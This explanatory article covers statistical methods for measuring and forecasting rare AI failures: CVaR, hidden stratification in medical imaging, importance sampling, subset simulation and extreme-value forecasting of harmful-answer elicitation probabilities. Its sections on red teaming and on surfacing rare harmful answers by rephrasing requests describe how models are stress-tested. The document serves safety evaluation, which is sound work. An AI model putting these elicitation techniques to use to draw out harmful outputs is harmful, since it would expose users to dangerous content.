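Evaluators of AI systems have borrowed two measures from finance, which has long dealt with rare, ruinous losses. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the smallest amount that the cost stays at or below in at least 99% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the mean cost of the worst 1% of cases.

In the example, 98.9999% of cases cost nothing, so the 95% VaR is 0 and the 99% VaR is 1. The 99.9% VaR is also 1, and would still be 1 if the rare error cost a billion. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Kisiala, 2015) lists among VaR's disadvantages that it gives no information about losses beyond the chosen level.

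CVaR does include those losses. Let q be the worst share of cases, v the VaR, t the probability of a cost above v, and T the amount that those costs contribute to the expected cost. Then

CVaR = (T + v(q − t)) / q

In the worst 1%, the rare errors contribute T = 1, and common errors costing v = 1 each make up the rest, contributing 0.009999. The average cost over the worst 1% is therefore (1 + 0.009999) / 0.01, or about 101.

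The term v(q − t) matters when many cases have the same cost. A simpler definition, the mean of all costs at or above VaR, works for continuous costs but can fail otherwise, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out. For the worst 5% here, VaR is 0 and every case costs at least 0, so the simpler definition would average over all cases and give 1.01 instead of the correct 20.2.

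| Worst share of cases | True VaR | True CVaR | Usual CVaR estimate from 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20.2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 101 | about 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |

The last column shows that CVaR doesn't solve the sampling problem. The worst 1% of 10,000 test cases is 100 cases, and their mean cost is about 1 if none is a rare error and about 10,000 if one is. The CVaR estimate is too low or too high by about the same factor as the sample mean, because nearly all the cost lies in the tail. CVaR is still useful when the sample includes the tail, because it distinguishes a system that costs 1.01 in every case from one that usually costs nothing and occasionally costs a million.

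*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to eleven language models. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three models, two of them among the eleven, rated the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The main result was the CVaR of the combined harm score at the 95% level, which is the mean score over each model's worst 45 or so prompts. The paper argues that averages hide large differences in the tail, but its summary table gives only weak support for this. The average and the CVaR rank the models in the same order, except that two neighbors, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. Their averages were nearly equal, and their CVaRs differed by 8%. The highest average was almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR was only five times the lowest. A tail of 45 prompts also can't contain many errors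 that occur less than once in a thousand prompts, so the study doesn't test whether CVaR would reveal them.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Testers sometimes overlook costly errors even when the test set contains them, because nobody has labeled the cases that matter most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and medically distinct conditions, and a model can do well on the label as a whole while doing badly on one of them.

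Their most worrying example was a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUC, a score that is 1 if it ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 if it guesses, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had probably learned to recognize the drain, which undiagnosed patients don't have. Untreated cases are life-threatening, while treated ones are usually benign. A bigger test set with the same labels would have measured the overall AUC more precisely but would not have revealed this gap.

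A hip-fracture model in the same paper detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by those rates, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed. That share is uncertain because the model missed so few fractures, but the researchers found the lower detection rate statistically significant.

Experts could reveal such gaps by labeling every subtype in advance, but this takes a lot of their time and finds only the subtypes they think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases without being told what to look for. On the pneumothorax images, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subtypes.

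In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays, where its accuracy was 87%. Across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and race, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Across 15 groups found by a clustering algorithm, it ranged from 61% to 92%. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, but its accuracy was still 89% because most of the group had normal hearts.

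These figures probably exaggerate the hidden differences, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. If it groups together patients whom the model classified as sick, the model will appear to detect almost every sick patient in that group and misclassify almost every healthy one. The group with 61% accuracy fits this pattern, with 98% of enlarged hearts detected but only 2% of normal hearts recognized. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

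A low score on a group doesn't necessarily mean costly errors, either. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer detector was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so at least 680 of the roughly 700 errors were false alarms, which usually do much less harm than a missed cancer.

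### When rare errors can be ignored

Some weak spots don't matter much. On the bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall. They thought the weaker performance was unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Developers have limited time, and one could argue that they should focus on common errors and give little weight to rare ones.

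This advice is sound if p times c is small and the loss is recoverable. An error that occurs once in a million cases and costs 10 units adds 0.00001 to the expected cost. In the running example, eliminating it would lower the expected cost as much as reducing the common error's rate by a tenth of a percent of its current value.

It is hard to show that p times c is small, because the test did not measure p. By the rule of three, a developer who sees no errors in 10,000 cases can be confident that a given kind of error adds less than 0.001 units per case only if it costs about 3 units or less. For a more costly error, she needs more cases or some other evidence that the error is rare. She also has to consider the rare errors together, because a thousand kinds that each add 0.001 units per case add one unit in total, as much as the million-unit error.

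Recoverability matters because relying on an average means assuming that later cases can make up for earlier losses. Suppose a company starts without reserves, charges 2 units per case and pays for all the harm its system does. Its expected profit is 0.99 units per case. But it needs about 500,000 cases to save the million units that one rare error would cost, and the chance that the error happens before then is about 40%. If it does, the company goes bankrupt before it can earn the profits that would have balanced the loss. An insurer with many such clients could absorb the loss for a premium of slightly more than 1 unit per case, if someone had measured p well enough to set the premium.

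Runaway answers from a language model can meet both conditions. If a provider caps answers at 50 times their normal length, and one in 100,000 reaches the cap, the extra text adds about 0.05% to the bill, which the provider can pay and keep operating. This figure covers only the cost of generating text. If the model is controlling something during a runaway answer, the provider has to count any resulting harm separately.

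The expected-cost formula can account for a permanent loss with a larger c, without a separate condition for recoverability, if whoever sets c includes everything the loss prevents, such as the company's future profits. This works less well when the loss falls on someone who gets none of the gains. A patient who dies of an undetected pneumothorax is not compensated by a million correct readings of other people's X-rays, and no choice of c changes that. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) observes that even choosing to minimize the average loss involves "an implicit value judgement" about how to weigh typical mistakes against rare, egregious ones. A developer who ignores a rare error because it contributes little to the average also makes this judgment, often on behalf of the people who would bear the loss.

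## Sampling likely failures more often and correcting the estimate

A developer can only show that a rare error hardly matters if she can measure how rare it is. With ordinary sampling, that takes many tests, because nearly every case will pass. Often, though, she has some idea where the failures are. Someone testing a self-driving car would expect more trouble on a wet road at night than on a dry one at noon. If she only tested more wet nights, her measured failure rate would be too high. Importance sampling lets her test them more often and then correct the result, so that it still estimates the failure rate in actual use.

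### How the correction works

Let P(z) be the probability of input z in use, and let f(z) be 1 if the system fails on z and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the sum over all possible inputs

μ = Σ P(z) f(z)

Now let Q be another distribution, which the tester chooses. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) changes nothing:

μ = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × f(z)

This is an average over inputs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as P(z)/Q(z) instead of 1. The tester therefore draws n inputs from Q and calculates

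estimate = (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

Each failure is weighted by P/Q, where P is the input's probability in use and Q is its probability of being drawn for the test. If a tester draws an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input that occurs in use and can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn.

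Suppose 1% of inputs are risky and fail 1% of the time, while the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random from real use expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If she instead takes half of her 10,000 draws from the risky inputs, she expects about 50 failures. Risky inputs make up 50% of her draws but only 1% of real use, so she weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and estimates a failure rate of 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001. With 50 failures, the relative error is about 1/√50, or 14%. She would need about 500,000 random draws from real use to match that.

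The same weights work for costs. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million error cost a million units and contributed 1 unit to the expected cost. Suppose the tester knows that this error occurs only in a region containing 0.01% of inputs, where it has a 1% chance. She again takes half of 10,000 draws from that region and sees about 50 of the errors, each with a weight of 0.0002. Together they add the correct amount to her average, 50 × 0.0002 × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 1 unit. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million draws to estimate this contribution as precisely.

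If every input either always fails or always passes, the ideal Q draws only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Every draw then has weight μ, the failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this Q without already knowing μ and which inputs fail, but an approximation can still save a lot of testing.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for such an approximation for agents trained to control a humanoid body or drive a simulated car. A good agent fails too rarely for testers to learn which situations cause its failures, so they learned this from related but weaker agents and tested the good agent more often in situations like those where the weaker ones failed. They reported finding failures and estimating failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with ordinary sampling. The speedup depends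 on whether the good agent fails in the same situations as the weaker ones.

### Learning where a model fails

Kim, Gu and colleagues found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that language model failures can be surprisingly concentrated. They turned nine grade-school math problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version several times, and each model's majority answer counted as its final answer.

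One template asks how much sugar goes into a drink, given the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. In 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures, the ratio had exactly one cup of water, and the model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons needlessly. In a problem about colored juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about a fruit harvest, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, involved a field of 35 units.

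Kim and colleagues did not need to know these values beforehand. They used the cross-entropy method, which learns Q from the failures it finds:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current Q. At the start, Q is the same as P.
2. Run the model and keep only the inputs on which it fails.
3. For each value of each blank, work out its share of the failures, weighting every failure by P/Q so that values already favored in Q do not count too heavily.
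4. Move each value's probability in Q a tenth of the way toward that share, and repeat.

In the sugar problem, one cup of water appears in a fifteenth of the versions. If those versions account for 86% of the failures, their share of the draws should rise from 7% to about 15% after one round and 58% after ten. Kim and colleagues stopped after ten rounds and mixed P back into Q, so that between 10% and 50% of the final draws came from P. If 10% of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10.

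They measured the saving by how many times more inputs ordinary sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval. To make this practical, they stored 16 to 40 answers to each version and drew from those instead of running the models again. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the harvest problem, but it depended heavily on how many answers went into each vote.

| Answers per vote | Gemini's failure rate | Saving |
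|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87% | 1.1-fold |
| 8 | 0.13% | 2.8-fold |
| 16 | 0.095% | 156-fold |

Taking a vote over more answers removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that the model makes consistently. By Kim and colleagues' measures of concentration, practically all the failures that remained after the 16-answer vote came from a single multiplication, apparently 35 × 43, which occurs in only one in 540 versions of the problem. Such concentrated failures are about as favorable to importance sampling as possible. Of the 52 savings they report with 10% of P mixed in, the median is about 2.8-fold and the second-largest is 17-fold.

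A model can make 80% of its errors on one value and still yield such a small saving because of the other 20%. If the tester samples the remaining inputs in their ordinary proportions, she measures that fifth of the failure rate no more efficiently than before, so the saving is at most a factor of five. In general, if a share r of the failures comes from inputs that are not sampled more often, the saving is at most a factor of 1/r. Kim and colleagues expect their method to help less when a model answers only once, as in normal use, because random slips are then more common.

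Still, the method could measure differences that an ordinary test would probably miss. On a problem about the length of a fish, GPT-OSS-20B failed 0.0254% of the time, Gemini 0.0328% and Qwen 0.0614%. All three are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS. The 99% confidence intervals are about 0.002 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap. With 10,000 ordinary draws, a tester would expect about three failures from GPT-OSS and six from Qwen, which is too few to tell them apart. But the ranking applies only to that template. On a problem about dice, GPT-OSS failed 2.6% of the time and Gemini 0.3%.

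The cross-entropy method can't update Q until the tester finds a failure. If a model fails once in a million inputs and the tester draws ten batches of 10,000, she has a 90% chance of finding no failures. In that case Q never changes, and she has done ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues left out nine combinations of model and template for this reason.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

The math experiments varied the input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the input fixed and estimated its elicitation probability for harmful answers. They sampled from a version of the model altered to err more often. If c is the prompt, x₁ to xₖ are the altered model's answers, and h(x) is 1 when a judge program rates an answer harmful, their estimate is

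(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the altered model would. A tester with access to both models can calculate p and q exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Like Broadwater, Angell and colleagues found that a handful of answers per prompt can miss failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, the judge flagged the answers to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had at least one flagged answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. Some of this increase may come from false flags. A judge that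 wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and importance sampling does not correct them.

The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 ordinary samples would be unlikely to include a single failure. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them.

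Small changes in wording could move the probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. With the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its most dangerous paraphrase. An exact rate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues also use a different technique, extrapolating from their estimates to requests they have not tested.

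### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into several common ones. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 is hard to observe, but if it lies at the end of four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, a tester can measure each step with a moderate number of samples. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

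P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) used a closely related method called multilevel splitting to estimate the share of inputs on which a neural network violates a stated requirement. Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, uses subset simulation to estimate how often a language model's answer runs far too long.

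RareTrap turns a list of random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, sends it to the model and records the length of the answer. After 1,000 prompts, it keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. The length of the shortest of those answers becomes the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind the 100 prompts and accepts a new prompt only if its answer also passes the threshold. After another 900 runs, it has a new set of 1,000, all above the threshold, and again keeps the top tenth.

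With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the last set reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one answer that long in the same number of runs. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 100,000 runs to match it. The prompts are not independent, because each new one is a variation on an old one, so the real advantage is smaller.

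Eshra and colleagues needed between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations to estimate the rarer events. Their advertised figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies to cases where at least a tenth of the prompts triggered the behavior and ordinary sampling was enough. In four settings where they also ran ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

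*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that works while the model is still writing. Suppose the model has started 100 answers to the same prompt, each representing 1% of the probability. At a checkpoint, 98 of them look bland and two look like they might turn toxic. The program discards some of the bland answers and copies the suspicious ones until it has 50 of each. The bland answers still represent 98% of the probability, or 1.96% each, and the suspicious ones represent 2%, or 0.04% each. The model then continues all 100, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint. If five of the suspicious answers end up toxic and none of the bland ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

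All the text comes from the original model, so the tester does not need a second distribution or a ratio of probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the answers, but bad grouping can make it very inefficient. They tested the method on a tiny story-writing model whose continuation of one prompt turned toxic about 1.2 times in 100,000. Their best grouping, based at first on the model's internal state and later on a toxicity score, was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only about 0.4 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, because the score a few words into a story poorly predicted how the story would end.

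Even the best version gave unreliable estimates in a single run. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, its estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues also tried the method of Angell and colleagues on this task, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had about 2.9 in 100,000, so that method was less precise than using no importance sampling at all. Liu and colleagues report that some averages came within a few percent of the true rate, but they estimated that rate from about 13 toxic stories in a million, which leaves it uncertain by more than a quarter.

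Staged methods also need a measure of progress toward the failure. Length works well because a 20,000-token answer passes through every shorter length first. Many serious errors have no such measure. A program that mistakes a person for a gorilla does not necessarily make milder mistakes first.

### Missed regions and unstable weights

In the first example, the tester knew that inputs outside the risky region never fail. Suppose she only believed this, and those inputs actually fail once in 10,000 times. The true failure rate is then about two in 10,000, twice what she expected. If she draws only from the risky region, she will miss the other failures, and her estimate will be about half the true rate however many draws she makes. The estimate is now biased because Q gives zero probability to some inputs that can fail.

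Taking half of the draws from the supposedly safe region restores the guarantee but doesn't help her much in practice, because there is a 61% chance that those 5,000 draws contain no failure. She would then report one failure in 10,000 with an error of 14%, which is far too small. By the rule of three, 5,000 draws without a failure only rule out failure rates above 0.06% in that region, and a rate that high would make the total about seven times her estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of draws she needs to measure the failures she expects, but not the number she needs to rule out failures elsewhere.

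If one failure does turn up in the supposedly safe region, her estimate triples. Inputs there have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so this one failure counts as much as 99 failures in the risky region. A common check is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over the weights w of the failures. It equals the number of failures if their weights are all the same. With 50 failures of weight 0.02 and one of weight 1.98, it is only 2.3, so her 51 failures are worth about as much as two or three ordinary ones. If the unexpected failure had not appeared, the same check would have given 50 and no warning.

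Weights are especially unstable for long text because the per-token ratios multiply. Suppose an altered model makes every token of one harmful answer 5% more likely than the original model does, and every token of another 5% less likely. After 100 tokens, the first answer has a weight of about 1/130 and the second about 170. The second therefore counts more than 20,000 times as much as the first, even though the two models differ by only 5% on each token.

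A tester can also miss failures if she changes the definition of failure after sampling. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues set up each method to find very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate under the looser definition was 29 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12 in 100,000, because it had concentrated on the worst stories and rarely produced milder ones. Weighted Ensemble estimated between 28 and 33, depending on how it grouped the partial answers.

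### How closely samplers imitate real failures

To get steady weights, a tester needs a sampler that produces the same failures as the original model in roughly the same proportions. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this in *PosteriorBench*. They generated a billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, using 20 real user prompts. Each prompt received 50 million answers. They searched the answers for simple patterns such as profanity, a Chinese character or the word "goblin". This gave them 21 tasks with known rates between one in 100,000 and one in ten, and genuine examples for comparison.

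Each method had to produce a sampler that shows the behavior in at least 10% of its answers. Xun and colleagues scored each sampler by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same answer. A score of zero means that the sampler's examples follow the same distribution as the original model's.

No method was accurate with little compute. Choosing a good system prompt from many candidates took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behavior kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, and no training method from earlier work was clearly better. For profanity in answers to the question "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", the sampler with the selected prompt scored 25, meaning that a typical profane answer from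 the original model was about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times less likely among the sampler's profane answers than among the original model's. Fine-tuning reduced the score to about 3 but took 3.7 million runs.

Fine-tuning the sampler requires so many answers from the original model that a tester could use them to measure the rate directly. The original model swears in 5.6 of every 100,000 answers to that question, and Xun and colleagues spend about three quarters of the fine-tuning budget on collecting its answers. A tester who collected that many would have about 150 profane answers, enough to measure the rate to within 8% by counting them. The sampler might still be useful for studying what the failures look like.

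Xun and colleagues confirmed that samplers with lower divergence gave more accurate estimates of the rate. Every method they combined with the original model also improved when it shaped only the start of the answer and the original model wrote the rest. Divergences were similarly high in their tests on two larger models, with around 30 billion parameters. They tested only methods that can learn from a yes-or-no label, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so the results give little evidence about staged methods such as RareTrap.

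### Rates for artificial inputs

Even a correct estimate applies only to the distribution P that the tester specified. RareTrap's prompts are strings of tokens that a random process picks from the vocabulary of a second language model. When Eshra and colleagues switched to a different second model, the estimated rate of endless repetition in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5% to 0.09%. They say their figures are for comparing models under a common set of prompts, and neither number is the rate among real users. The provider's safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to normal traffic.

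Kim and colleagues' math problems look much more natural, but their distribution is also artificial because every value of a blank is equally likely. Real recipes probably use one cup of water more often than one time in 15. If half of them used one cup, Qwen's failure rate on the sugar problem would be about 6.5 times as high, because 86% of its failures involve one cup. A tester who later learns the real proportions can put them into P and recalculate the weights without running the model again, as long as her samples cover the inputs that matter. For open-ended requests to a chatbot, nobody can write down P.

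Angell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating a separate rate for each prompt. An overall rate would require knowing how often people send each one. They used prompts designed to cause failures because ordinary ones would have produced too few to check the method. They suggest modeling realistic prompts in future work.

### Why finding failures does not give their rate

Developers also look for failures by adversarial search, often called red teaming, in which people or programs try many inputs and follow up on the ones that seem to be working. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts and 50 of them produce dangerous answers. The team should not report 5% as the model's failure rate. It chose each prompt because it seemed likely to fail, so the 5% depends on the team's choices at least as much as on the model.

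Importance sampling also favors likely failures, but the tester knows how strongly she favored each one and can divide by that. A red team usually knows neither Q, how likely a person was to think of a particular trick, nor P, how often users will type something like it. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails but doesn't measure the probability of those failures under a distribution fixed in advance. Two models could each fail within an hour of searching, one on inputs that make up a thousandth of its traffic and the other on inputs that no user will ever send.

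A red team that finds no failures in 1,000 prompts cannot use the rule of three either. The prompts are not a random sample, so they do not put an upper bound on the failure rate. They are still some evidence of safety, perhaps better evidence than 1,000 random prompts if the team is skilled, but the strength of that evidence is hard to quantify.

Search has a clear advantage when developers need to fix a failure, because a single example may be enough to work on. Its results can also guide importance sampling. If a search had shown that Qwen mishandles one cup of water, a tester could have sampled that value more often from the first draw instead of waiting for the cross-entropy method to find it. She could then have corrected for the extra sampling, because she would know the value's exact share of the template, one in 15.

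The rate can also matter less if some users are looking for failures. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions may appear in only one in a billion ordinary requests, but once somebody publishes it, anyone can copy it. The old rate then no longer describes how often people use the prompt, and the developer has to stop it from working however rare it was.

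## Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Importance sampling needs examples of failure, which a tester may not have. Deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The tester can instead measure how close the system came to failing on each case it passed, then extrapolate from the closest calls to forecast failures over many more cases.

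### Near misses in a clean test

Suppose two language models each refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. With the first model, every request has an elicitation probability below one in a trillion. With the second, the most effective request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Both models get a perfect score, and the rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the failure rate, 0.3%. But the second model came much closer to failing, and a million requests would probably include some that are more likely to elicit a dangerous answer than any of these 1,000.

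A tester can write a bad answer herself and calculate the probability that the model would give it, even if the model has never given a bad answer in testing. This takes one run of the model, while measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of runs.

Other systems have comparable scores. An image classifier gives every label a probability, so a tester could rank photographs of people by the probability of "gorilla" even if that label was never the classifier's top choice. For an agent that moves through a grid, Schwarzer and Niekum use expected regret, how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one.

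### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned elicitation probabilities into a forecast. They assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The method has five steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher p.
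3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all inputs that score above each one. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score is at about one in 1,000 and the tenth-highest at about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. To forecast the one-in-n input, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

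Suppose the one-in-100 input has p = 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 input has p = 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points continues as follows:

| Input | −log p | Score ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.73 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity divides −log p by 1.5, which raises the score by about 0.41. The riskiest input in the test would fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 inputs is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

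The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1, because the score can rise without limit while p only gets closer to 1. If the tester drew a straight line through log p itself, the forecast probability would rise a hundredfold at each step, reaching 1 at one in 100,000 and an impossible 100 at one in a million.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is

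1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its location and spread. When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in x.

The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expect them to be by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Picking the most effective of n requests is also a kind of optimization, so they guess that it follows a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try forecasting with a straight line, but whether to trust the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

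A forecast from ten scores is also sensitive to each score. If the one-in-1,000 input in the example had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.0003. If it had p = 10⁻³, the forecast would rise to 0.18.

### Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, which can give very different impressions of the same system.

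Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. In the example, it is about 0.017 for 100,000 inputs and 0.065 for a million. This risk matters most if someone can find the input most likely to produce the failure and repeat it.

Behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it counts only inputs that cause the failure more than half the time. The line in the example reaches 0.5 at about one input in 2.4 billion.

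Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the system answers each of n inputs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example holds for all rarer inputs, the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure) is about 12% for 100,000 inputs and 73% for a million, even though the most dangerous of the million would typically fail only about one time in 15.

The failure rate in the expected-cost formula is the average elicitation probability over all inputs, which is about 1.3 in a million in the example. More than 90% of it comes from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 inputs contains about one of those. If the same test recorded only passes and failures and found no failures, it could only rule out failure rates above 0.3%, which is over 2,000 times higher. The tester gets the lower figure by measuring near misses and assuming that the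 line continues beyond the tested inputs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers calculated the probability that each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each) would respond with a particular harmful sentence. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability for any request among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true maximum.

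Their baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten, so it extrapolates from typical requests. The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude. An error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
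| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer with one test set can't tell whether her forecast is one of these.

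The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

Larger tests improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. With 100 test requests, the line's average error was about 2.0 orders of magnitude, not far below the baseline's 2.4. With 1,000, its error fell to 1.3, while the baseline's hardly changed. Jones and colleagues suggest that the top ten of a larger test are more likely to fall in the part of the tail where the line holds. Chance also contributes to the error. For behavior frequency, averaging the forecasts from many test sets cut the error in half, but a developer with many test sets would combine them into one.

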